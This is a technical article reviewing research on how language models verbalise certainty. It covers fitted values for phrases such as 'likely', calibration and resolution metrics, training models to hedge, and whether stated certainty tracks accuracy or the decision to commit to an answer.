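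Rescaling would explain it. Suppose the fitted values had two decimals and ran from 0.60 to 0.91, and were then stretched to run from 0 to 1. The original range is 31 hundredths, so every stretched value would be a multiple of 1/31, with the lowest phrase at exactly 0 and the highest at exactly 1. The values before stretching would then be 0.60 for "likely", 0.71 for "very likely" and 0.81 for "almost certain". The 0.60 is invented, but the differences between phrases would be the same for any range of that width. The appendix describes no rescaling of these tables, and Duan and colleagues mention stretching scores in this way only as a step before computing ECE, so whether they rescaled these values will remain unclear until they publish the counts.

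Even unscaled values would measure how accurate a model is when it uses a phrase, rather than what it takes the phrase to mean. If GPT-4o tends to write "likely" on the hardest questions, the phrase gets a low value, although GPT-4o may interpret it as 70 percent in someone else's sentence. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-4o, for such interpretations directly. On average, the models rated "very likely" higher than "likely", as people do.

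The values fitted for GPT-3.5 Turbo can have little to do with what the phrases mean. On SciQ, "not certain" got 0.960 and "almost certain" got 0.880. On MedQA, "highly probable" got 1.000 and "highly likely" got 0.008. People don't use near-synonyms that differently, so a more plausible cause is that the phrases appeared only a handful of times, some on easy questions and some on hard ones. "Over time", which expresses no certainty, got the same value as "I think" on SciQ, so a fit that includes such words may reflect which topics the model answers well.

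### Testing on the answers used for fitting

If an evaluator fits a phrase's value and checks it on the same answers, the phrase is perfectly calibrated by construction. Its value is the share of those answers that are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

This happens even when the phrases are meaningless. A model that is right 70 percent of the time could attach one of 20 phrases to each answer at random. If each phrase appears five times in 100 answers, some phrases will by luck have five right answers and others only two, so their fitted values will be 1.0 and 0.4. On those 100 answers, the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is about 0.75, which is better than VOCAL's result for GPT-4o on SciQ. On new answers, the model is right 70 percent of the time whichever phrase it uses, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the ECE rises to about 0.17.

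The published studies avoid this mistake by testing the values on questions that weren't used to fit them. The risk is greatest when someone fits values to a small evaluation and reports the result as the model's calibration. It also grows with the number of phrases, because each phrase then has fewer answers.

Separate questions from the same set are still an easy test, since they are about as difficult as the questions used for fitting. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, also tested fitted values on other sets. They used seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and seven question sets covering subjects including law, medicine, mathematics and common sense.

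| | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, fitted and tested on the same set | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| ECE, fitted on one set and tested on another | 0.177 | 0.118 |
| ECE, numbers the model stated itself | 0.166 | 0.076 |
| Rank correlation of phrases between sets | 0.21 | 0.28 |

On average, when phrase values fitted on one set were applied to another, their error more than doubled and they became slightly worse than the models' own numbers, which used no labelled answers. GPT-4o's own numbers were better than its fitted phrase values even on the set used for fitting.

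The low rank correlation is the more serious problem. An evaluator could correct for a set's difficulty if the values only shifted up or down between sets, but the order of the phrases changed too. A phrase that went with GPT-4o's better answers in one subject could therefore go with its worse ones in another. Rare phrases don't explain the low correlation, because Liu and colleagues had dropped phrases with fewer than ten uses, and the average was still 0.21 when they raised the minimum to 100. However, phrases with nearly equal accuracy can swap places by chance.

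They also found that a phrase's accuracy rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set, with an average correlation of 0.76. If a model says "fairly certain" about nearly everything, the phrase's value is close to the share of questions the model gets right. The models rarely used a phrase to mark answers that were almost sure to be wrong. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and set had any phrase with an accuracy below 10 percent.

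More accurate models used phrases more consistently across question sets, but this trend comes from only seven models, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. Duan and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they applied values fitted to one model to another model's SciQ answers, with AUROC staying between 0.60 and 0.72. But the questions came from the same set, so the values may have worked partly because the models find the same topics hard.

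### A phrase as a distribution

Fixed and fitted values both reduce a phrase to one number. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead represent each phrase as a Beta distribution, as Yeh and colleagues do for whole statements. "Maybe", for example, could be Beta(2, 2), a broad hump centred on 0.5.

To compute ECE, they let each answer count in several bins at once. With four bins of equal width, an answer marked "maybe" counts as 0.16 of an answer in the lowest bin, 0.34 in each of the middle two and 0.16 in the highest. The share right in a bin is then a weighted average:

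share right in bin = sum of the weights of right answers in the bin ÷ sum of all weights in the bin

The rest of the calculation is the same as before. Wang and colleagues use 100 bins and find that the calibration curves are smooth and hardly depend on the number of bins.

The measure can give a broad phrase a calibration error even when the model's accuracy matches the phrase's average value. Suppose a model says "maybe" every time and is right exactly half the time. Its ECE is zero if "maybe" has the single value 0.5, but about 0.19 if it has the distribution Beta(2, 2), because accuracy is then 50 percent in every bin, including those near 0 and 1. The calculation treats the spread as if the model had claimed different probabilities on different occasions. If the spread comes from readers who disagree about the word, some of that error is due to the word's vagueness rather than the model's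 judgement. The result is therefore not comparable with an ordinary ECE.

Wang and colleagues also correct miscalibration in a different way. They keep the meaning of each phrase fixed and change which phrase appears. Their first application was to radiologists, who can't usefully hear that their "likely" is worth 0.58 but can learn to write "may" instead. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how much the ECE would change if one replaced the other:

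cost of replacing phrase k with phrase l = (ECE after the change − ECE before) ÷ share of answers with phrase k

An optimal transport algorithm, which finds the way to move quantities from one set of places to another with the lowest total penalty, then calculates how many uses of each phrase to replace with another. It might change 30 percent of a model's "likely" answers to "maybe" and leave the rest. A further term limits how much the overall mix of phrases can change. Without it, the algorithm might replace almost every phrase with a single vague one, which would be well calibrated but useless.

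Wang and colleagues tested this on three models from 2024, which chose from 12 phrases. GPT-4o had supplied the phrases and a distribution for each. The table compares the ECE before correction, after giving phrases fitted values, and after replacing phrases. The fitted values come from histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy in its bin. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues reduced each distribution to its mean, so the figures are ordinary ECE values.

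| Model and questions | Before | Fitted values | Replaced phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Replacing phrases worked about as well as fitting values in most cases, even though it can only choose among 12 phrases. Readers can also take the replacement phrases in their usual sense, whereas they need a table to use fitted values. On SciQ, two of the models were already well calibrated, and neither correction helped them. Both methods need labelled answers. The replacement plan for TruthfulQA, where the models were very overconfident, would make GPT-4o underconfident on SciQ.

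Wang and colleagues also report better calibration with GPT-4o's phrases and distributions than with those from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey. For GPT-4o on SciQ, the error was 0.11 with its own list and 0.20 with the survey. The two lists contained different phrases, so this doesn't show that models understand their phrases better than people do. If these figures use the distribution-based ECE, the spread in the survey answers could also have raised the error.

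### Training a model to follow a table

The opposite remedy is to keep the table fixed and train the model to use its phrases to match. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem, then trained it on about 10,000 examples to state that accuracy after its answer. In one version it wrote a percentage, and in another it chose one of five words, from "lowest" to "highest", each covering a fifth of the scale. The label depended only on the type of problem, so GPT-3 might learn to say "low" after 10 × 10 = 100 because it usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers.

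After training on addition and subtraction, GPT-3 also judged its answers to other kinds of problem. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its percentages were off by 16 points on average, compared with 31 for a constant percentage chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division the constant did better, with an average error of 8.5 points compared with GPT-3's 19. The words performed about as well as the percentages. Lin and colleagues also found that meaningless names for the five levels worked slightly better than meaningful words, so GPT-3 could evidently learn the levels without drawing on what "low" and "high" mean.

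Eikema and colleagues used ordinary phrases and a different target. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, doesn't use right answers at all. It teaches a model to express its sampling agreement through the table of nine phrases described earlier, from "impossible" to "certain". They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and computed:

agreement = 1 − share of the other answers that contradict this one

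If seven of the ten answers name the same director and three name other people, each of the seven conflicts with three of the other nine. Its agreement is therefore 0.67, which the table maps to "likely". A second model then worked the phrase into the sentence, or a template added it at the end ("It is likely."), and the researchers trained the original model on the results.

They score each answer by how close its phrase is to its agreement:

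faithfulness = 1 − |phrase value − agreement|

Scores are averaged within ten bands of agreement and then across the bands, so that common levels of agreement don't dominate. A score of 1 is perfect, and a model whose phrases are unrelated to its agreement gets about 0.5. The table shows the results on PopQA for three small open models.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, phrase in the sentence | Trained, phrase at the end |
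|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Asking models to hedge barely helped, but training them to do so helped a great deal, except when Tülu 3 had to put the phrase at the end. The gain carried over to other question sets: OLMo2 13B trained only on PopQA but scored 0.76 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 0.77 on TriviaQA. This is stronger evidence of transfer than there is for fitted values, probably because the training target is the model's agreement with itself, which varies with the difficulty of each question.

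GPT-5 judged the phrases in these tests using instructions based on the same table, so the scores show that the models learned the table, not that readers understand them better. The choice of table mattered little. When Eikema and colleagues replaced all nine phrases with others, such as "maybe" and "good chance", OLMo2 13B scored 0.80.

Training lowered accuracy modestly. With phrases in the sentence, OLMo2 13B's share of right answers fell from 23.6 to 21.9 percent on PopQA and from 44.7 to 41.4 percent on Natural Questions. Prompting the model to hedge had raised its accuracy on Natural Questions to 48.0 percent, and the drop from that figure is twice as large.

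The trained model's phrases also come fairly close to its accuracy overall. If each phrase counts as the midpoint of its band, OLMo2 13B's average stated certainty on PopQA was about 29 percent, seven points above its share of right answers. That average could hide large errors at individual levels. The wording is also strange, since the model calls its own suggestion "impossible" or "almost impossible" in more than half of its answers. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers name the same wrong director, their agreement is 1, and the training teaches the model to call the answer "certain".

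## What a mismatch shows about a model's uncertainty

Suppose a model writes "I'm pretty sure" after an answer, picks "possible" for the same answer from a list, and writes 95 percent when an evaluator asks for a number. The model may attach unusual numerical values to its words, in which case a conversion table made for that model would fix the problem. Or the model may have no stable internal measure of how sure it is of this answer, in which case no table can help. A single comparison can't separate these explanations, because either would produce a disagreement.

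### Five causes and their tests

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Different phrase values | Compare the order of the answers in the two formats | The order is the same but the numbers differ |
| Random variation | Repeat each format, with small changes of wording | A format disagrees with itself about as much as with the other format |
| Misread instructions | Reverse the scale | The numbers don't reverse |
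| An effect of the list | Reorder, add or remove options | The choice follows the position or the neighbouring options |
| No stable quantity | Compare the responses with the model's behaviour | No format predicts behaviour, even after many repeats |

If the mismatch comes only from the numerical values assigned to the phrases, a model might choose "likely" whenever it writes 95 percent and "possible" whenever it writes 80. Human readers would misunderstand both words, but the rank correlation between the formats would be 1. The comparison has to use individual answers, because averages can agree even if a model writes 95 after every answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models' stated certainty was on average 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. With a differently worded prompt, every model was still overconfident and the gap changed by less than 10 points in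 four of the five models, but a model that always wrote 95 would show similar stability.

An evaluator can reverse the scale by asking how likely the answer is to be right and, separately, how likely it is to be wrong. The two numbers should add up to 100. If the model writes 90 both times, it has either ignored which question was asked or written a habitual number. Misreadings are harder to notice when they affect only some questions. If a model reads the scale backwards on a random half of the questions, its correlation with another format can fall to about zero even though its certainty is stable.

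A good way to test how a list of options affects a model's answer is to remove an option that the model didn't choose. If a model picked "fairly certain" from six labels, removing "not certain" shouldn't change its choice.

Repeating each format is the best place to start, because the evaluator can't interpret any other comparison without knowing how much results vary within a format. The comparison with behaviour should come last. A model with a stable degree of certainty should more often repeat the answers it is surer of, and more often submit them when wrong answers lose points. But noise and misread scales also weaken this relationship, so a weak one is little evidence against a stable degree of certainty until the evaluator has checked for them.

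### How much disagreement noise can cause

Random variation lowers, or attenuates, the correlation even between formats that measure the same thing. Let each format's score be the sum of a shared quantity and an independent error, each with a variance of 1. Both scores then have a variance of 2, half of it shared, which is a reliability of 0.5. Only the shared quantity makes them rise and fall together, so their covariance is 1:

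expected correlation = 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.5

A small sample may produce a higher figure by luck, but formats this noisy would usually fall short of the 0.60 standard set by Ghosh and colleagues. Noise of that size still wouldn't explain their result for numbers and labels, because correcting for it by dividing the observed correlation of 0.126 by 0.5 gives an estimated true correlation of only 0.25.

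Averaging repeated responses reduces the noise. If one response has reliability r, then for k responses with independent errors:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single response has a reliability of r = 0.5, averaging four responses raises it to 0.8 and averaging nine raises it to 0.9. If noise is the only cause of a mismatch, the correlation between the formats should therefore rise towards 1 as the evaluator averages more responses in each format. If it levels off at 0.3, something besides noise is contributing to the mismatch.

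The repeats need different wordings as well as fresh runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, measured by running the same prompt again, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by rewording it. A model that always gives its most probable response could have almost perfect test-retest reliability but poor parallel-forms reliability. Xia and colleagues had to vary the wording to discover that Mistral Large switched between 0 and 100 percent.

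Some newer models are much more reliable than 0.5. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of a request for a number between 0 and 1, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, and found correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. If two formats were each that reliable and measured the same thing, they should correlate at about that level, so noise couldn't explain a correlation of 0.25 in these models. But the two wordings were almost identical, and a larger change might lower the correlation.

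In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models, including two versions of GPT-3.5, add "certain" or "uncertain" to their answers. Across individual questions, the rank correlation between these labels and token probability was between 0.13 and 0.38, partly because the models had only two words to choose from. Sorting the answers by token probability and averaging them in ten groups raised the correlation to 0.75 or more in six of eight cases. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on questions about celebrities' parents, it stayed at 0.12, so noise in single answers doesn't fully explain the weak correlation there.

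### Calibration without much information

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated certainty with two other signals on 842 questions. The stated certainty came from the five labels between "certain" and "no idea". The first signal was the agreement among ten sampled answers. The second was the output of a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree.

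The comparison uses resolution, which measures how far the share of right answers differs between levels of certainty:

resolution = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (share right in group − share right overall)²

Suppose two forecasters rate the same 100 answers, 30 of which are right. The first says "30 percent" every time. This gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but the resolution is also 0, because all the answers fall in one group whose accuracy matches the overall share. The second says "80 percent" for 30 answers, of which 21 are right, and "10 percent" for the other 70, of which nine are right. The second forecaster's ECE is 0.05, which looks worse, but the resolution is 0.069, and only these ratings help anyone decide which answers to check.

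The last row of the table shows the scores for always stating the overall share of right answers, which was 28 percent.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated certainty had about half the calibration error of sampling agreement but also about half the resolution. Sampling agreement had the better (lower) Brier score, which depends on both. Stated certainty achieved about 16 percent of the highest possible resolution on these questions, 0.202, and sampling agreement achieved about 31 percent. Sampling agreement takes roughly ten times as much computation.

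The low calibration error doesn't mean the models' labels were accurate before adjustment. Ghosh and colleagues describe this stated certainty as calibrated, apparently because they had first adjusted it for each combination of model and question set. After adjustment, it never exceeded 50 percent in nine of the ten combinations.

The adjustment may also account for much of the remaining resolution. Suppose half the questions come from a set where 10 percent of the answers are right and half from one where 46 percent are. Stating "10 percent" for every question in the harder set and "46 percent" for every question in the easier one gives a resolution of 0.032, even though it doesn't distinguish between questions within either set. Some evidence suggests this happened. The correlation between stated certainty and the probe rose from 0.086 before the adjustment to 0.83 after it, and Ghosh and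 colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty. If all the signals gained equally from those differences, the advantage of sampling agreement within a set is more than twofold.

### Whether hedges match a model's own variability

A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so its wording might reflect its confidence faithfully but fit the facts badly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, therefore compared a model's hedges with how well its repeated answers agreed, rather than with its accuracy. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three Gemini models on PopQA and Natural Questions. Another model judged how probable each answer would seem to a reader from its wording alone. They compared this judgement with the share of 20 further answers that didn't contradict the original answer.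 This comparison gives the faithfulness score that Eikema and colleagues later used.

With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their answers varied a great deal, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges helped most with Gemini Ultra on PopQA, where the score reached 0.70. Hedging still correlated only weakly with agreement between a model's repeated answers, because the models hedged some answers that they gave every time and did not hedge others that they often changed.

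Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline, which is what a model scores if it never hedges. But if levels of agreement were spread evenly over the scale, a model that attached "about even" to every answer would be off by 25 points on average and score 0.75, which is higher than the best result in the study. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging more, even if it doesn't hedge the answers that warrant it, and some of the improvement from Eikema and colleagues' training could have come from this. The correlation between hedging and agreement is a better test.

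*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 16 models and ten question sets. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask for hedges, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. In 14 of the 16 models, how decisive the answers sounded did not correlate significantly with how much they agreed with one another. These correlations use averages for whole question sets, so the two could still be related across individual answers. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own certainty raised faithfulness by up to 61 percent.

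All these scores depend on how people interpret the words, so a model that used them consistently but in an unusual way would score badly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoided this problem by calculating each phrase's value separately for each model, as the average sampling agreement of the sentences in which the model used it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets.

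On new questions from the same set, a phrase's value was off by 8 to 16 points on average, depending on the model. On other sets it was off by 12 to 29. For most models, the order of the phrases on different sets had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 when sentences with no hedge were counted as a phrase. Without those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the five models the main text compares this way, only the small Qwen3 1.7B kept its order of phrases.

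So these models distinguish hedging from not hedging more reliably than they distinguish one hedge from another. Differences between models in the values they assign to phrases can't fully explain this, since the test used each model's own values. Noise may explain part of it, because phrases with nearly equal values can change order by chance.

Sampling agreement is also only one possible standard for judging a model's wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of reasoning models in three ways at each step of their written reasoning. On a set of very hard expert questions, the wording of QwQ 32B conveyed a certainty of 0.55. Its measured confidence was 0.82 from hidden states (the model's internal activations) combined with token probabilities, 0.61 from token probabilities alone and 0.70 from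 sampling. The model therefore hedged too much by 27, 6 or 15 points, depending on the measure.

Some of this spread comes from arbitrary scales. Gani and colleagues divided the token-probability measure by eight and capped the result to get a number between 0 and 1. A different divisor would have moved that number closer to or further from the confidence expressed in the wording. Comparing ranks would avoid the problem. Anyone who claims that a model misreports its internal confidence should at least name the measure of confidence they used.

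### Certainty and the decision to commit

A model's behaviour provides a test that doesn't depend on any of these measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their certainty. Kumaran later showed each model its answer and let it either commit, in which case a fictitious user would see the answer, or abstain and say "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they stated their certainty. The study tested whether stated certainty predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness.

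Four of the models answered without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. Each took multiple-choice questions from both SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, and rated its certainty on a scale of ten labelled levels and, separately, from 0 to 100. Kumaran compared these ratings with the probability the model assigned to the answer letter.

| | Letter probability | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
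| AUROC for right and wrong answers | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Median AUROC for correctness, shared part removed | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Median AUROC for the decision, shared part removed | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The labels predicted whether the model would answer or abstain better than they predicted correctness in every combination, and the numbers usually did too. But given this result alone, stated certainty could still be just a poor estimate of correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its certainty is below 60 percent, its certainty predicts the decision perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness.

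To test whether the labels were only a noisy version of the same evidence as letter probability, the best available indicator of correctness, Kumaran removed from the labels whatever the two shared. If they were, the remainder should predict nothing. It still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When he instead removed from letter probability what it shared with the labels, the remainder still predicted both the decision and correctness.

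He concludes that stated certainty reflects a readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that it is right. The same numbers could also arise if the model judges its chance of being right from useless cues that letter probability doesn't contain, such as how obscure the topic seems. Its stated certainty would then be a sincere but bad estimate of correctness. Either way, the remainder is more than random noise, because it predicts a decision the model later makes in response to a different prompt.

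The activations of Gemma 4 support this. A probe that read them just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstaining and 0.53 for correctness. Kumaran also isolated a pattern of activity that went with stated certainty but not with letter probability. Shifting the model's activations towards the low-certainty end of that pattern made it abstain more often. He ran this last experiment on only one model.

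Four reasoning models gave similar results on up to four question sets each. Their labels predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 0.16. This evidence is weaker because Kumaran showed these models their written reasoning both when rating their certainty and when deciding whether to abstain. A phrase such as "I'm not sure about this" in the reasoning could both lower the rating and prompt the model to abstain.

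These results seem to conflict with those of Ghosh and colleagues, whose models often stated 90 percent or more and then passed on the question. But Kumaran's models were much larger, judged an answer they could see, and had no scoring rule. The rating format can also hide a usable signal, as in one of Kumaran's own cases. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 wrote 100 in over 98 percent of its numerical ratings, so they predicted almost nothing. Its labels for the same answers still helped predict which ones it would withhold.

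### A usable instrument or no stable state

One view is that stated certainty is a usable measure as long as the evaluator keeps the format and conversion table fixed. On this view, a mismatch between formats is no more troubling than different readings from two thermometers with different scales. Tao and colleagues take a similar position. They found that most models expressed certainty poorly in words, but careful prompting made these verbal expressions competitive with other measures in both calibration and discrimination.

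*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROC values for confidence signals of all kinds mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. A signal of that quality can help decide which answers to check first, but using it to filter answers can remove many correct ones.

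Changes that occur while the format stays fixed are a problem for this position. Liu and Cohan used the same instruction about hedging throughout, yet the phrases' values and order still changed from one question set to another. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* found the same when it compared phrases with accuracy. An evaluator who fixes the format must therefore also fix the kind of question, but a user's next question may be of a different kind. Gemma 4's ratings of 100 are another problem, since a fixed format doesn't help if the model always gives the same response in it.

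The opposing position is that stated certainty changes with the format because it doesn't reflect a stable internal state. The model produces a plausible number or phrase for each prompt, much as it would continue any other text. This accounts for the low correlations between Ghosh and colleagues' formats, the habitual round numbers that Dai and Wang found, and the large round-trip errors of the smallest models. If models have no fixed value for "possible", that would also explain why, in Belem and colleagues' study, the models' own knowledge affected how they interpreted another speaker's use of the word.

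The idea that a model makes up its certainty for each prompt doesn't explain Kumaran's results well. If it did, that certainty should not predict a later decision after controlling for letter probability, and changing the related activations should not change the decision. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) adds evidence from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also one of Ghosh and colleagues' five. It identified the internal components behind the model's inflated certainty on PopQA, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the certainty question. Six to eight of the ten most important components were the same each time. However, shared components don't guarantee equal responses, and all the rewordings were close paraphrases.

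Low correlations between formats also can't establish this position until an evaluator has ruled out noise, reversed scales and a ceiling at 100. Ghosh and colleagues' design doesn't rule these out.

For the larger models, the evidence suggests that some stable quantity underlies stated certainty, though it predicts whether the model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Fixing the format makes this quantity easier to measure but doesn't turn it into a probability of being correct. For models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, the question is open. A direct test would ask for certainty about each answer several times in each of several formats, then check whether the part common to all formats predicts what the model does next. None of these studies does all of this.

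### What a reader hears

Readers interpret a model's certainty phrases as they would a person's. Suppose a model writes "possible" whenever it has an 80 percent chance of being right, in every format and on every topic. A patient who reads that a dangerous drug interaction is "possible", and takes this to mean 40 percent, underestimates the risk by half. When a model expresses different levels of certainty in different formats, a reader who sees a sentence and another who sees a label can also infer different probabilities for the same answer.

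Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which people treat round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise. A model that writes "87 percent" may therefore seem to have a basis for that precision.

People also allow for a speaker's motives. Speakers hedge to be polite, especially towards someone of higher status, and strengthen claims to persuade. A listener who knows this can discount a salesperson's confidence or take a junior colleague's "might" as a firm warning. The same adjustments can mislead when applied to a model, because its hedges depend on its training and the conversation so far. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67 percent of the time, but hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer.

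*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured how well readers judge a model's reliability from its text. People read answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' own confidence scores, for every model and on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The confidence scores contained useful information about which answers to trust, but the explanations didn't convey it.

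Publishing a table of the probabilities that a model's phrases correspond to would probably not close this gap, since more than half of the readers who had a link to such a table in Wintle and colleagues' experiment never opened it. Wang and colleagues replaced the phrase before the reader saw it, which leaves the reader nothing to look up.
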